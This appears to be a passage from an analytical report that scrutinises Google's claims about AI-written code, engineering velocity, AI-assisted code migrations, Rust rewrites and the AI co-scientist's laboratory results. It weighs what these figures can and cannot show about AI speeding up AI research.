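The Indian Express reports that the changes freed more than 300 tebibytes (TiB) of memory once Google rolled them out, and that Google estimates total savings of 500 TiB to 1 pebibyte (1,024 TiB). If that estimate includes the memory already freed, between 200 and about 720 TiB is still a projection. Business Today also describes the 300 TiB as freed. InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Greek text that reads like a Google press release, instead presents the 300 TiB as an estimate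 of what the changes could free. The more detailed accounts agree that Google has already freed this memory, but all the accounts rely on information from Google.

The 300 TiB saved equals the memory of 600 servers with 512 GiB each. That would be at least 0.7% of the fleet's memory only if Google had fewer than about 86,000 such servers, so the saving is probably much smaller than the Borg rule's. It may also be less useful than it appears, because new jobs can't use memory freed on a machine with no spare cores. The reports do not mention any of it going to AI research.

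The 300 TiB and Google's larger estimate are both one-off totals, not monthly rates. Google may be able to repeat the procedure, since its software keeps changing and new waste will appear. But the easiest savings probably came early, and Google has not published how long the agents worked or how many of their proposals its engineers rejected.

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a smaller project, an 11-hour unattended run on Google's toolkit for building agents. Reviewers accepted two of Argon's optimisations and rejected four. The accepted changes cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40% and made the toolkit load 21% faster when starting fresh. Because the toolkit is open source, outsiders can repeat these timings, which they cannot do for the data-centre savings.

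## The share of Google's new code written by AI

AlphaEvolve and Argon's agents each improved a handful of programs, but the number Google quotes most often about its own use of AI is the share of all its new code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, put that share at more than a quarter in October 2024 and about three quarters in April 2026. Six months later he called the number "like meaningless". It doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, and it depends heavily on the rule for counting code as AI-written, which Pichai has left out of his public statements.

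### Five statements in eighteen months

Pichai gave the first figure to investors on Alphabet's earnings call of 29 October 2024. McKenna (2024), in *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*, treated it as one of the company's answers to critics who doubted that its AI spending was producing results. The wording comes from TechRadar's *Alphabet CEO says more than a quarter of new code at Google*. The figures for April and late 2025 come from Kanchwala (2026), *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, and the June 2025 figure comes from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. The latest figure comes from Pichai's (2026) blog post *Cloud Next ‘26*. Singh quotes its key sentence in full in *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*.

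| Date | Speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | Pichai, on an earnings call | "more than a quarter" of new code, "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" |
| April 2025 | Pichai | "well over 30 percent" |
| June 2025 | Pichai, on a podcast | "around 30%" of code "uses AI-generated suggestions" |
| Late 2025 | Alphabet's chief financial officer | "nearly half" |
| 22 April 2026 | Pichai, in a blog post | "about 75%", "AI-generated and approved by engineers" |

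In the April 2026 post, Pichai wrote that the share had been 50% the previous autumn. It therefore rose as much in the half-year before the post as it had in the whole year before that. He linked the rise to agents, writing that engineers now direct "fully autonomous digital task forces" and that one complex code migration went six times faster than engineers alone could have managed a year earlier.

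All five figures come from Google's management, and outsiders can't repeat the count because most of Google's code is private. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls Pichai's claims about speed "pretty impossible to fact-check", and the same is true of the share of code written by AI.

### How to count AI's part

In 2024, engineers mostly used AI as autocomplete. A model suggested the next few words or lines, and the engineer pressed a key to accept them. An agent instead takes a description of a task, edits the files, runs the tests and submits a finished change for review. A company can measure autocomplete by logging accepted characters, but that log would not include an agent's code, because engineers don't accept it a few words at a time.

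Suppose a team submits ten changes in a week, containing 2,000 new lines of equal length. An agent wrote one change by itself, which added 1,000 lines of tests. Engineers wrote eight more with autocomplete, typing 700 lines and accepting suggestions for another 200. They typed the last change, which was 100 lines long, without AI.

| Counting rule | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Characters accepted from autocomplete, out of all characters accepted or typed | 200 / (200 + 800) | 20% |
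| Lines that AI wrote, out of all new lines | 1,200 / 2,000 | 60% |
| Changes containing any AI-written code, out of all changes | 9 / 10 | 90% |

If the team counted only changes that an agent wrote from start to finish, its share would be 10%. Google DeepMind's October 2026 assessment of its own research counts pull requests written by agents, so its percentage is not directly comparable to Pichai's 75%.

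Google has used more than one rule to calculate this share. In a June 2024 post on AI in the company's software engineering, Google researchers used the first rule in the table, left pasted text out of the total, and found that AI accounted for half of the characters. Four months later, Pichai put the share of new code at just over a quarter. AI's contribution is very unlikely to have halved in that time, so he was almost certainly using another rule. His total may have included pasted text, or code from editors without autocomplete, either of which would lower the percentage.

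It is unclear whether Pichai's rule stayed the same between 2024 and 2026. The first and last statements are worded almost identically, which suggests some continuity. But an engineer "accepts" a suggestion and "approves" a finished change, and the June 2025 phrase, code that "uses" suggestions, could cover a line in which AI supplied two words. If the 2024 figure came from an autocomplete log, Google must have extended the rule to include code written by agents. In the example, switching from the first rule to the second would raise a team's share from 20% to 60%, even if nobody changed how they worked.

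Some of the rise is surely real, since agents can write far more code than autocomplete could, but it is impossible to say how much without knowing the rule Google uses to count AI-written code. The share also depends on smaller choices, such as who gets credit when an engineer rewrites a third of an agent's code before submitting it, and whether code moved from one file to another counts as new. None of these counts include deleted lines, although removing unnecessary code may be an engineer's most useful work in a given week.

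Other companies' figures can't show whether Google is ahead or behind unless the companies count AI-written code in the same way. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* compares Google's share with two surveys. In one, by the software company Sonar, 979 people estimated the share of their own 2025 code that AI had "generated or significantly assisted", and the average answer was 42%. In the other, for the software company New Relic, 67% of 200 American technology managers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code between 51% and 75%, including code that AI had significantly refactored (restructured). Both surveys covered only people or companies already using AI, and both rely on estimates, not logs. Snap reported 65% in April 2026, according to Semafor, and Anthropic also publishes its own share.

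### Why a high share need not mean faster work

Pichai gave AI's share of new code but not the total amount, so even an exact share wouldn't show whether Google is producing more code. When AI's share rises from 50% to 75%, the human share halves. Engineers could be writing half as much code as before while the total stays the same, which might free a lot of their time. They could also be writing as much as before while the total doubles, which might free none of their time but produce far more software.

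The share can also rise if AI writes longer code for the same work. Suppose an engineer and a model each build half of a feature. If each half takes 100 lines, AI's share is 50%. If the model instead uses 300 lines for its half, AI's share is 300 of 400 lines, or 75%, even though the feature does the same thing. Google's figures for autumn 2025 and April 2026 were also 50% and 75%. Nothing published suggests that longer code explains the increase, but the percentage alone isn't enough to rule it out.

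Lines also differ in how long they take to write. Tests, configuration files and code that follows an existing pattern fill many lines but need little thought, and people give these to a model first. If the easiest 75% of lines took 30% of engineers' coding time, a model that wrote them instantly would save that 30%. The saving over the whole working week would be smaller, because engineers spend only part of it coding.

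AI also adds work for engineers, since Pichai's wording implies that they approve all of the code it generates. If a task takes an hour by hand but needs 10 minutes to describe to an agent, 30 to check and 25 to correct, using the agent takes five minutes longer, even though nearly all the code counts as AI-generated.

In a controlled study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. EconoTimes reports that the study covered 16 developers and 246 tasks in projects they knew well, using tools from early 2025. In a follow-up in February 2026, METR saw tentative signs that newer tools made people faster, but it could not estimate the gain reliably. The developers and tasks were no longer representative, and time was hard to track when someone ran several agents at once. The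 original result is therefore a poor guide to Google's engineers in 2026, but it does show that developers can make real use of AI and still take longer to finish.

When AI makes code easier to write, people also write things they would otherwise have skipped. Kanchwala describes how a Google team used Antigravity, the company's platform for coding agents, to turn an idea into a working prototype of the Gemini app for Mac in a few days. If Google wouldn't have built the prototype by hand, the prototype's code raised the share of code written by AI without saving anyone time.

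The share can also understate AI's contribution. If an agent spends an hour tracing a fault through dozens of files and an engineer then types a one-line fix, the line counts as human-written even though AI did most of the work. This could be a large omission for AI research, where much of the effort goes into finding out why an experiment failed and the resulting code may be very short.

The 75% figure therefore can't be used as the share of time in Amdahl's law. It also covers the whole company, and AI researchers write only part of its code. The share of their code written by AI might be higher, since they know the tools best, or lower, since their code is less routine.

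### Complaints from staff and the use of Claude Code

404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reports that employees have been sharing jokes that AI is bad at writing code and makes their jobs harder. The memes aren't evidence of how many engineers agree or whether anyone's work has slowed down, and people joke about tools they rely on. But the complaint is compatible with Pichai's figure, because if AI writes three quarters of the code and engineers check it, their work could become more tedious even if they finish sooner.

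Some of Google's own AI researchers chose to use a competitor's coding tool, which is stronger evidence that Google's tools had fallen behind. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, citing Business Insider, reports that some Google DeepMind employees have permission to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The article suggests that Google probably had no real alternative to offer them. It also mentions a dedicated Google DeepMind team that was trying to catch up with Anthropic. This is apparently the "strike team" for coding models mentioned in Big Technology's *Google Cloud’s NEXT Big Moment*, published the same month.

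In July 2026, Pichai conceded that Google needed to improve at coding but rejected the idea that it was losing to its rivals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*). Argon has since narrowed or closed the gap. Kantrowitz writes in *Sundar Pichai*, an October 2026 interview, that Argon beats the latest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic on coding benchmarks. Pichai told him there were still "pockets where we know we need to do better".

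The use of Claude Code also makes the 75% harder to interpret. The Decoder says that Google's engineers use Gemini for this work, and exceptions may be very rare. But if Google counts code from any AI system, Anthropic's tool wrote part of that share. Google DeepMind applies its Frontier Safety Framework to its own models, so if Claude Code made Google's researchers faster, that would not bring Gemini closer to the framework's acceleration threshold, even though the next Gemini might arrive sooner.

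### What Google tracks instead

In an October 2026 interview with Alex Kantrowitz for the *Big Technology Podcast*, Pichai said the percentage of Google's new code written by AI had become "like meaningless", because "every part of code we now touch is influenced by AI deeply", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

That reason applies only if Google counts every change that AI has influenced, because that share can barely rise once it nears 100%. The share of lines AI wrote would still be informative. A rise from 75% to 90%, for instance, would mean that the human share had fallen from a quarter to a tenth. Code can also be "influenced" by AI without being "generated" by it, so the remark isn't evidence that AI now writes nearly all of Google's code.

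He had already expressed doubts about the number on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025, when he followed the 30% figure with "or whatever it is" and said that the most important measure was engineering velocity, or how fast the company's engineers get things done. Velocity is much closer to what the acceleration threshold is about, though it is harder to measure.

In October 2026 Pichai said that the number of changelists had risen by 30% and rollbacks had fallen by a third in the four weeks since Google launched Argon, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. A changelist is Google's name for a set of code changes submitted together, much like a pull request. A rollback undoes a change that has caused trouble. Pichai added that engineers were using Argon for projects affecting millions of lines of code, and told Kantrowitz that its arrival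 had been "a steep point of inflection" for the company's developers.

These figures are more useful than the code share because they describe the amount of finished work and give some indication of its quality. If Google were just producing more bad code, we would expect more rollbacks. The size of the improvement depends on whether the number of rollbacks or the rate per changelist fell by a third. If the number fell by a third, the rate fell to about half its earlier level (0.67 / 1.3). If the rate fell by a third, the number fell by only about 13%, because there were 30% more changelists.

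Neither figure isolates the effect of Argon, and Mint cautions that they don't show how much of the gain comes from AI or whether it will last. Over just four weeks, engineers may have used the new model to clear a backlog of simple jobs, and faults that take longer to surface would not yet have led to rollbacks. The quotation gives no baseline, and a busy autumn month would compare well with a quiet summer one. Changelists also vary in size. An agent that splits one large change into three small ones triples the count, and small changes are less likely to need undoing, so both of Pichai's figures could improve even if no more work gets done.

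Even if the 30% reflected a real gain in output, the gain would be in software engineering across Google, measured against a recent period when engineers already had other AI tools. The acceleration threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, but in this figure a changelist that rearranges a settings menu counts as much as one that makes Gemini's training more efficient.

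## Timed migrations and controlled trials of Google engineers

Google has studied how much time AI saves its engineers, which counts of lines and changelists don't measure. The evidence comes from a randomized trial and several code migrations, which adapt existing code to a new library, language or chip. The time savings range from about a fifth on one programming task to more than four fifths on some migrations, but several of these figures are engineers' estimates.

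### A trial with the tools of 2024

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *How much does AI impact development speed?* In June and July 2024, they recruited 96 full-time Google engineers who knew C++ and had worked at the company for at least a year. A random half switched on three AI features in their code editor, and the other half switched them off. One feature completed code as the engineer typed, another adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and the third edited code in response to a written instruction. Unlike today's agents, none of these features could carry out a whole task alone.

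Every engineer was given the same ten unfamiliar files, containing 474 lines of code, and had to add a service that logged messages from a made-up product and update the build and test files. The task was complete when all the tests passed. The researchers counted the time each person spent in the editor and in related tools such as code search.

Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. Individual times ranged from 4 minutes to four and a half hours, so the 18-minute difference is hard to distinguish from chance. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and experience with AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time by 21%, a task speed-up of about 1.27 times. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 40% cut to a 3% increase in time.

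Before adjusting for differences between engineers, such as how much they usually code, AI appeared to save 26% of the time, a statistically significant result. The adjusted result was not significant. Chance differences between the randomly assigned groups probably explain part of this change. In the AI group, 44% of engineers usually coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% in the other group, and these heavy coders were about 32% faster after adjusting for AI use.

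Other experiments make a gain of this size believable. Paradis and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed 26% more pull requests. But Google's task may have suited AI particularly well, because everyone had to work in code they had never seen. In METR's study, AI slowed down developers who were working on projects they knew well. Google's researchers were also evaluating their own company's tools, which outsiders can't use.

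The trial is still good evidence about Google's autocomplete-era tools, but it can't show how agents affect the same engineers' work in 2026. The paper warned that its estimate might not hold for later tools.

### Widening an identifier, step by step

Google reported larger savings from migrations. One of the first was in Google Ads, which gives each user, merchant and campaign a numeric ID. Many of these IDs were 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and Google expected to run out of numbers. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers converted 39 IDs to 64 bits over twelve months.

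Changing the type of an ID means editing one word, but the code that uses the ID may be anywhere in Google's shared repository. Ziftci and colleagues give the example of a toy shop whose software reads the first bit of a toy's ID to tell if the toy is new. The program reaches that bit by shifting a 32-bit ID by 31 places. If the ID becomes 64-bit, the shift has to be 63 places, but code with the old shift still compiles without a warning.

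To find affected code, a person first chooses an ID. Google's code index then finds every direct reference to it, and every reference to those references, up to five steps away. This search is deliberately too broad, so simple rules discard places that clearly don't matter and mark those that clearly need changing. Developers decide about the rest.

A version of Gemini trained further on Google's code then edits the files. It receives a whole file, the lines that probably need changing, and a short instruction in English. The instruction also calls for test values above 10 billion, because a test with small numbers would pass even if the code still couldn't handle large ones. The system makes three attempts at each file.

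The system then runs automatic checks, starting with those that need the least computation. It rejects an edit if it changes only the spacing, leaves code that a parser can't read, or seems unnecessary when the model rechecks it. It then builds the program and runs the tests. If an edit fails any check, a developer has to change the file by hand.

One of the three developers inspects every edit that passes, corrects it if necessary, and sends it to the team that owns the code. The 39 IDs involved 306 reviewers in 149 teams. Most small IDs needed nothing further, but teams had to gradually release the changes for the two largest IDs and watch for faults. The AI system did not help with this step.

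### How the engineers arrived at 50%

The project produced 595 changelists. The model wrote 36% of them alone and another 38% that developers then edited, while people wrote the remaining 26% without it. The model did 69% of the editing, measured by characters changed. Its mistakes included reformatting code for no reason and adding useless comments, and it was weak in Dart, a programming language scarce in its training data.

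The three developers estimated that the system had halved the total time compared with earlier manual migrations, but nobody had tracked their hours. They had also given feedback that helped shape the system, which may have made their estimate more generous. Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point out that the estimate roughly agrees with the model's share of the editing. This is weak support, because the share of edits the model made doesn't show how much time it saved.

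In an earlier migration, developers spent about two years converting a single ID by hand. With the new system's help, three people converted 39 in one year. These counts can't be turned into a speed-up because IDs differ enormously in size. Two of the 39 accounted for half of all the characters changed, while only 23 characters changed in the smallest.

In *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) also report the 50% time saving, which they say includes review and release. They had defined success as saving at least half of the time, so the estimate exactly met their target. It may still be right, but a timed comparison would have been more convincing.

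In another migration described in the report, Google moved 5,359 test files to a newer version of JUnit, a testing library for Java, changing more than 149,000 lines in three months. About 87% of the AI-generated code was committed unchanged. Reviewers couldn't keep up, so the team limited how many changes it generated each week, and a faster model would not have finished the migration any sooner.

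Another migration replaced an old Java library for dates and times. Expert engineers estimated a saving of 89% by comparing a set of AI-generated changes with their experience of doing such work by hand. The estimate applies only to small groups of files, and the project was unfinished. Larger groups were harder because the team had to order the changes correctly and coordinate with more reviewers.

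Nikolov and colleagues add that AI let Google complete migrations that had been stalled for years. This is a benefit, but it complicates the estimates of time saved, because some of these projects might have stayed unfinished without AI. Ziftci and colleagues' paper passed peer review for a software engineering conference, but outsiders can't reproduce either set of results because Google's code is private.

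### The sixfold claim of April 2026

Pichai said that one migration had gone six times faster than engineers alone could have managed a year earlier. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) explains that this migration converted machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX. Both are Google frameworks for building such models, but JAX is newer and better suited to TPUs.

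*A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent plans the conversion, using a list of everything the model's code depends on. A second agent passes the steps in small groups to a third, which writes and tests the code. The agents follow written "playbooks", some of which the team derived from two YouTube models that people had already converted.

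The sixfold figure comes from timing the conversion of two models. An expert needed about 16 hours to convert the smaller one by hand, but only about 2 hours to review and repair the agents' version until it was ready to train, a speed-up of 8. For the larger one, the times were 32 and 5 hours, a speed-up of 6.4. Experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 for small open-source models, since there was little manual work to save and someone still had to read the AI's code.

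Two models are a small sample, and it is unclear whether they are the same two that the team used to write the playbooks. If they are, the agents had guidance drawn from the finished conversions. The hours also exclude the effort of building the system. The paper compares agents with conversion by hand, so the figure doesn't measure a year of improvement in AI tools, although Pichai's wording suggests it does.

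The agents' code also needed substantial repair. Nikolov and colleagues tested the system on six other YouTube models, using checklists of the parts each converted model should contain. The full system's code satisfied 78% of the items on average, but only about 62% for the two largest models. A single agent without the planning and playbooks scored 40%. Another AI agent scored the code, and experts inspected some results. The checklists mainly measure whether parts are present, and many of the converted models were not yet in use, so the rate of subtle errors is unknown.

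Both timings cover only the coding, and the rest of a migration may take much longer. Rogers and Ranganathan say that work that used to take several months now takes a few weeks, but the longest time measured in the paper is 32 hours. Google has thousands of models to convert, and the paper estimates that doing so by hand would take hundreds of engineering years. If there were 3,000 models and the work took 300 engineering years, each model would take about five weeks on average. Coding would take four of those days if the model were like the larger one timed, and cutting the four days to five hours would shorten the migration by about 13%.

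### Rust rewrites and error rates

Google has published less about how long its 2026 Rust rewrites take. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon are translating C and C++ code into Rust, a language designed to prevent the memory errors behind many security flaws. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that the agents replaced 32,000 lines of libgav1, a video decoder. They are also rewriting more than 800,000 lines of Zircon, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system.

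The new decoder runs 2.7 times faster than an earlier Rust version and produces identical video. This doesn't show how quickly the agents wrote it, or whether it is faster than the original, which wasn't part of this comparison. Zircon is still going through audits, tests and review before Google can use the new code.

StartupCafe adds that the checks on such critical systems are both automatic and manual. Neither outlet reports how long the rewrites took, how long they would have taken by hand, or how many errors the reviewers found. Without those figures, the count of 800,000 lines measures only the size of the job, and checking the code may take people more time than the agents save.

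In an earlier project, Google's security team used AI to translate giflib, an image library, from C to Rust. The team checked the translation with differential fuzzing, which feeds the same generated inputs to the old and new programs and looks for different results. The library stayed as fast as before, but the project showed that AI translations need continuing human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

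Google has published a success rate for a different migration, which makes its software run on Arm processors as well as the x86 chips it was written for. *At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025) describes a test in which the team undid 245 changes that engineers had made without AI, then let an agent called CogniPort try to repair the code. CogniPort fixed 30% of the failing tests, and a later update to the post puts the rate at 73.5% with newer Gemini models. The post gives no figure for the engineers' time.

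### Why the company-wide gain was only 10%

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025, Pichai said Google estimated that AI had increased its engineering velocity by 10%. This is far below the savings on migrations, but the figures can all be right.

Working 10% faster means doing the same work in about 9% less time. By Amdahl's law, if AI cut the time for every coding task by 21%, as in the 2024 trial, coding would have to fill about 43% of engineers' working time to produce that gain. This is plausible, since 64% of the trial's participants reported coding four hours a day or less. If AI halved the time instead, the affected work would need to fill only 18% of their working time, or 11% if AI made it six times faster.

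The 10% is Google's own estimate, and it predates the widespread use of agents that Pichai described in 2026, so the gain may now be much larger. He later reported 30% more changelists after Argon's launch, but that figure doesn't replace the 10% estimate, because changelists and velocity are different measures. Both figures cover engineering across the whole company, not just AI research.

### Why migrations suit AI better than research code

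A migration usually starts with a working program, so engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, and existing tests catch many mistakes. A researcher trying a new training method has no old version that shows what the result should be. If the model performs badly, the idea may be poor or the code may contain a bug, and finding out which can take longer than writing the code.

This problem begins to appear even within a migration, as in the JAX conversion. TensorFlow and JAX's Flax library use different default settings for some common operations, so a literal translation can run without an error message and still behave differently. The simplest agent in Nikolov and colleagues' tests usually got a model's structure right but often left out the loss function, which measures the model's errors during training. Tests that compared the two versions numerically were difficult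 to set up and sometimes failed for harmless reasons, so the team relied on checklists and expert review.

Migrations also repeat the same kind of change thousands of times, so engineers can spend weeks refining the instructions and checks and still save time overall. Agents can work on many files at once. Research code may be used for only one experiment, and the result often determines what the researcher writes next. Agents can still prepare several experiments in parallel, but the researcher then needs enough computing power to run them and has to decide which results to trust.

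Better migration tools could still help AI research indirectly. Moving models to JAX lets Google use its TPUs more effectively, and automating the move frees engineers who would otherwise convert the models by hand. But the timed evidence comes from production models, with YouTube as the main test case, so it doesn't show that this work has sped up development of the next Gemini.

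## The AI co-scientist and other systems that propose research

Research often begins with deciding what is worth trying, before there is a defined goal like the intended behavior of migrated code or the score that someone must supply to AlphaEvolve. Google's best-known attempt to help with that decision is the AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini agents that propose hypotheses for scientists to test. Google introduced it in February 2025 in a preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist*, and *Nature* published a revised version in May 2026. The co-scientist's main laboratory tests were in biology, so they are only indirect evidence about AI research. Two other Google systems, one for scientific software and one for mathematics, are closer to AI research because they work entirely on computers.

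### How the co-scientist works

A scientist starts by describing a research goal in ordinary language. The description can be a single sentence or come with hundreds of papers, and it can include limits, such as which techniques the laboratory is able to use. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, explain that the system turns this into a plan with criteria for judging hypotheses. A supervisor agent then divides the work and the computing time among six specialised agents. In the published tests they all ran on Gemini 2.0, with different instructions:

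- The generation agent searches the literature and drafts the first hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
- The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer, using web searches to check whether a hypothesis is plausible and new.
- The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and runs a tournament between them.
- The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the system can drop duplicates and cover a wider range of ideas.
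- The evolution agent rewrites the leading hypotheses by combining them, simplifying them or borrowing analogies from elsewhere.
- The meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up, passes them to the other agents, and writes the final overview for the scientist.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a method from chess. In its usual form, a hypothesis with rating A should beat one with rating B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). For example, a hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. After each match, the winner takes points from the loser, and an unexpected win moves more points than an expected one. With a typical setting, the higher-rated hypothesis here would gain about 8 points for winning and lose about 24 for losing.

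The agents repeat this cycle of proposing, reviewing, ranking and rewriting for as long as the supervisor gives them computing time. Only the hypotheses and the notes in the system's memory improve, while the underlying models stay the same, as with AlphaEvolve. Gottweis and colleagues call this "recursive self-improvement".

The scientist can comment on a hypothesis, add one or change the goal at any point. People also decide which hypotheses to test.

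### What the ratings measure

Gottweis and colleagues recorded the ratings of hypotheses for 203 research goals, most of them in biomedicine. They split each run into ten equal stages and found that hypotheses from later stages had higher ratings, with no sign of levelling off. But the ratings come from matches between hypotheses that Gemini judges, so a hypothesis may rise because the agents have learned to argue for it well, whether or not it is true.

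Seven biomedical experts also set 15 difficult goals and wrote their best guess for each. The co-scientist's hypotheses eventually overtook both these guesses and other AI models' answers in the ratings. The experts themselves, on a small sample, preferred the co-scientist only slightly to a single model. They ranked the answers to 11 of the goals from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), comparing the co-scientist with three other models. Its average rank of 2.36 was the best of the four, but random ranking would average 2.5.

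### Drugs for leukaemia

Laboratory experiments are a better test of the hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues first used the co-scientist to search 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed its 30 highest-ranked suggestions and chose five to test on cancer cells.

Three of the five inhibited the cells. One of these, binimetinib, halved the growth of some leukaemia cells at a concentration of only 2 nanomolar (nM). But doctors had already tried it in a clinical trial, where it had little effect by itself on patients who had been through many treatments. The co-scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead.

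The researchers then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three of the top suggestions, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited the cells. The concentration needed to halve growth varied widely between cell lines:

| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 needed to halve growth |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | leukaemia | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 | leukaemia | 144 nM |
| TK6 | control, not leukaemia | 180 nM |
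| HL-60 | leukaemia | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 | leukaemia | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the control cells, which suggests that a dose could kill the cancer and spare healthy tissue. But two of the four leukaemia lines needed about five and ten times as much KIRA6 as the control cells, so a useful dose for those cancers would damage the control cells more than the leukaemia.

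The co-scientist also proposed combinations of drugs that should work better together than separately. The team tested seven of these combinations in two cell lines. Five worked better than the separate drugs in MOLM-13 and three did in KG-1a, but only two did in both.

These are respectable results for a first round of experiments. But it's unclear how much the co-scientist contributed to the success rates of three in five and one in three, because there was no comparison group of drugs that oncologists had picked on their own. The team also tested only highly ranked suggestions, so nobody knows whether those the tournament ranked low would have done worse, as they should if the ranking works. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on what such experiments can prove, concludes only that the system generated candidates with some laboratory support when experts guided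 it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that the tests are not evidence that the software can carry out experiments itself or that the drugs help patients.

### Liver fibrosis and a bacterial puzzle

The second project concerned liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Stanford researchers asked the co-scientist which epigenetic regulators (proteins that switch genes on and off without changing the DNA) a drug might target. Experts selected three of its top-ranked suggestions, and the researchers tested drugs against them on organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Gottweis and colleagues report that drugs against two of the three targets reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One of the effective drugs, vorinostat, already has American approval as a cancer treatment. According to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks*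 (2026), a scarring signal changes how cells package their DNA, and vorinostat reduced those changes by 91%. This laboratory result doesn't mean that the drug removes 91% of the scarring in a patient.

The third project tested whether the co-scientist could reach a conclusion that scientists had already reached but not published. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Some of these pieces build their own protein shell but need a tail from a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) to enter a new cell. The group wanted to know how the same pieces had spread to so many species. Its experiments showed that the shells can attach to tails from phages that infect different bacteria.

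The researchers gave the co-scientist the question and some background, but not their result. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

However, much of the answer had already been published. In 2023, the group had published a paper showing that these pieces of DNA spread by taking tails from phages, and *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the researchers had given this paper to the co-scientist. The system still had to suppose that the tails could come from a wider range of phages. Penadés replied that the evidence had been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together. Many good hypotheses combine published facts, and the people who knew these facts had not found this hypothesis obvious. But the result is weaker evidence of originality than a match with a completely unpublished discovery. The two days also cover only the hypothesis, since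 the group had already worked out which question to ask and done the experiments that confirmed the answer.

### From hypotheses to experiments

*Nature*'s reviewers examined the paper, though reviewers don't normally repeat the experiments. The journal published it on the same day as a paper on Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse that also interprets experimental data. Both teams say a scientist would always be involved, according to Nature Asia (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) announced that day that Google was starting to open the co-scientist to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. Google also offers a version to companies through its cloud business.

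In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected the co-scientist to laboratory equipment and extended it to carry out experiments and write papers. In one project, the system looked for a safer way to make a two-dimensional material that normally requires a dangerous etching process. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that after 25 rounds of human feedback it produced a material with a similar layered structure, but that the team had not yet confirmed the arrangement of the atoms. People led this materials work and shared the biology work with the system, which carried out the computer science project by itself. This difference makes sense because an agent can run a computing experiment without anyone handling equipment.

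In a chemistry project from autumn 2026, Google and the company Molecule.one combined Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry model, and a robotic laboratory. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the system took three days to propose a new reaction and a detailed plan, which chemists adjusted. The robots then ran 384 experiments, and the reaction failed in almost all of them. Chemists discovered that two ingredients used in nearly every experiment were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had noticed beforehand. After they replaced one ingredient, 37 of the next 96 attempts worked, followed by six of seven with a simpler version of the procedure. The whole project took only a month.

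### Software that improves against a score

Google's Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA, writes software for scientific problems whose answers a program can score. Gemini rewrites a program and the system scores the result, in a cycle much like AlphaEvolve's (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*). ERA arranges the versions in a tree, where each branch is a revision of an earlier program. It usually revises high-scoring versions but sometimes returns to a less explored branch. Users can add research ideas to the prompt, or the system can find them in published papers.

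ERA's developers built it by entering 16 Kaggle competitions, in which entrants try to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Searching the tree gave much better results than taking the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the same model. Expert advice improved the results further.

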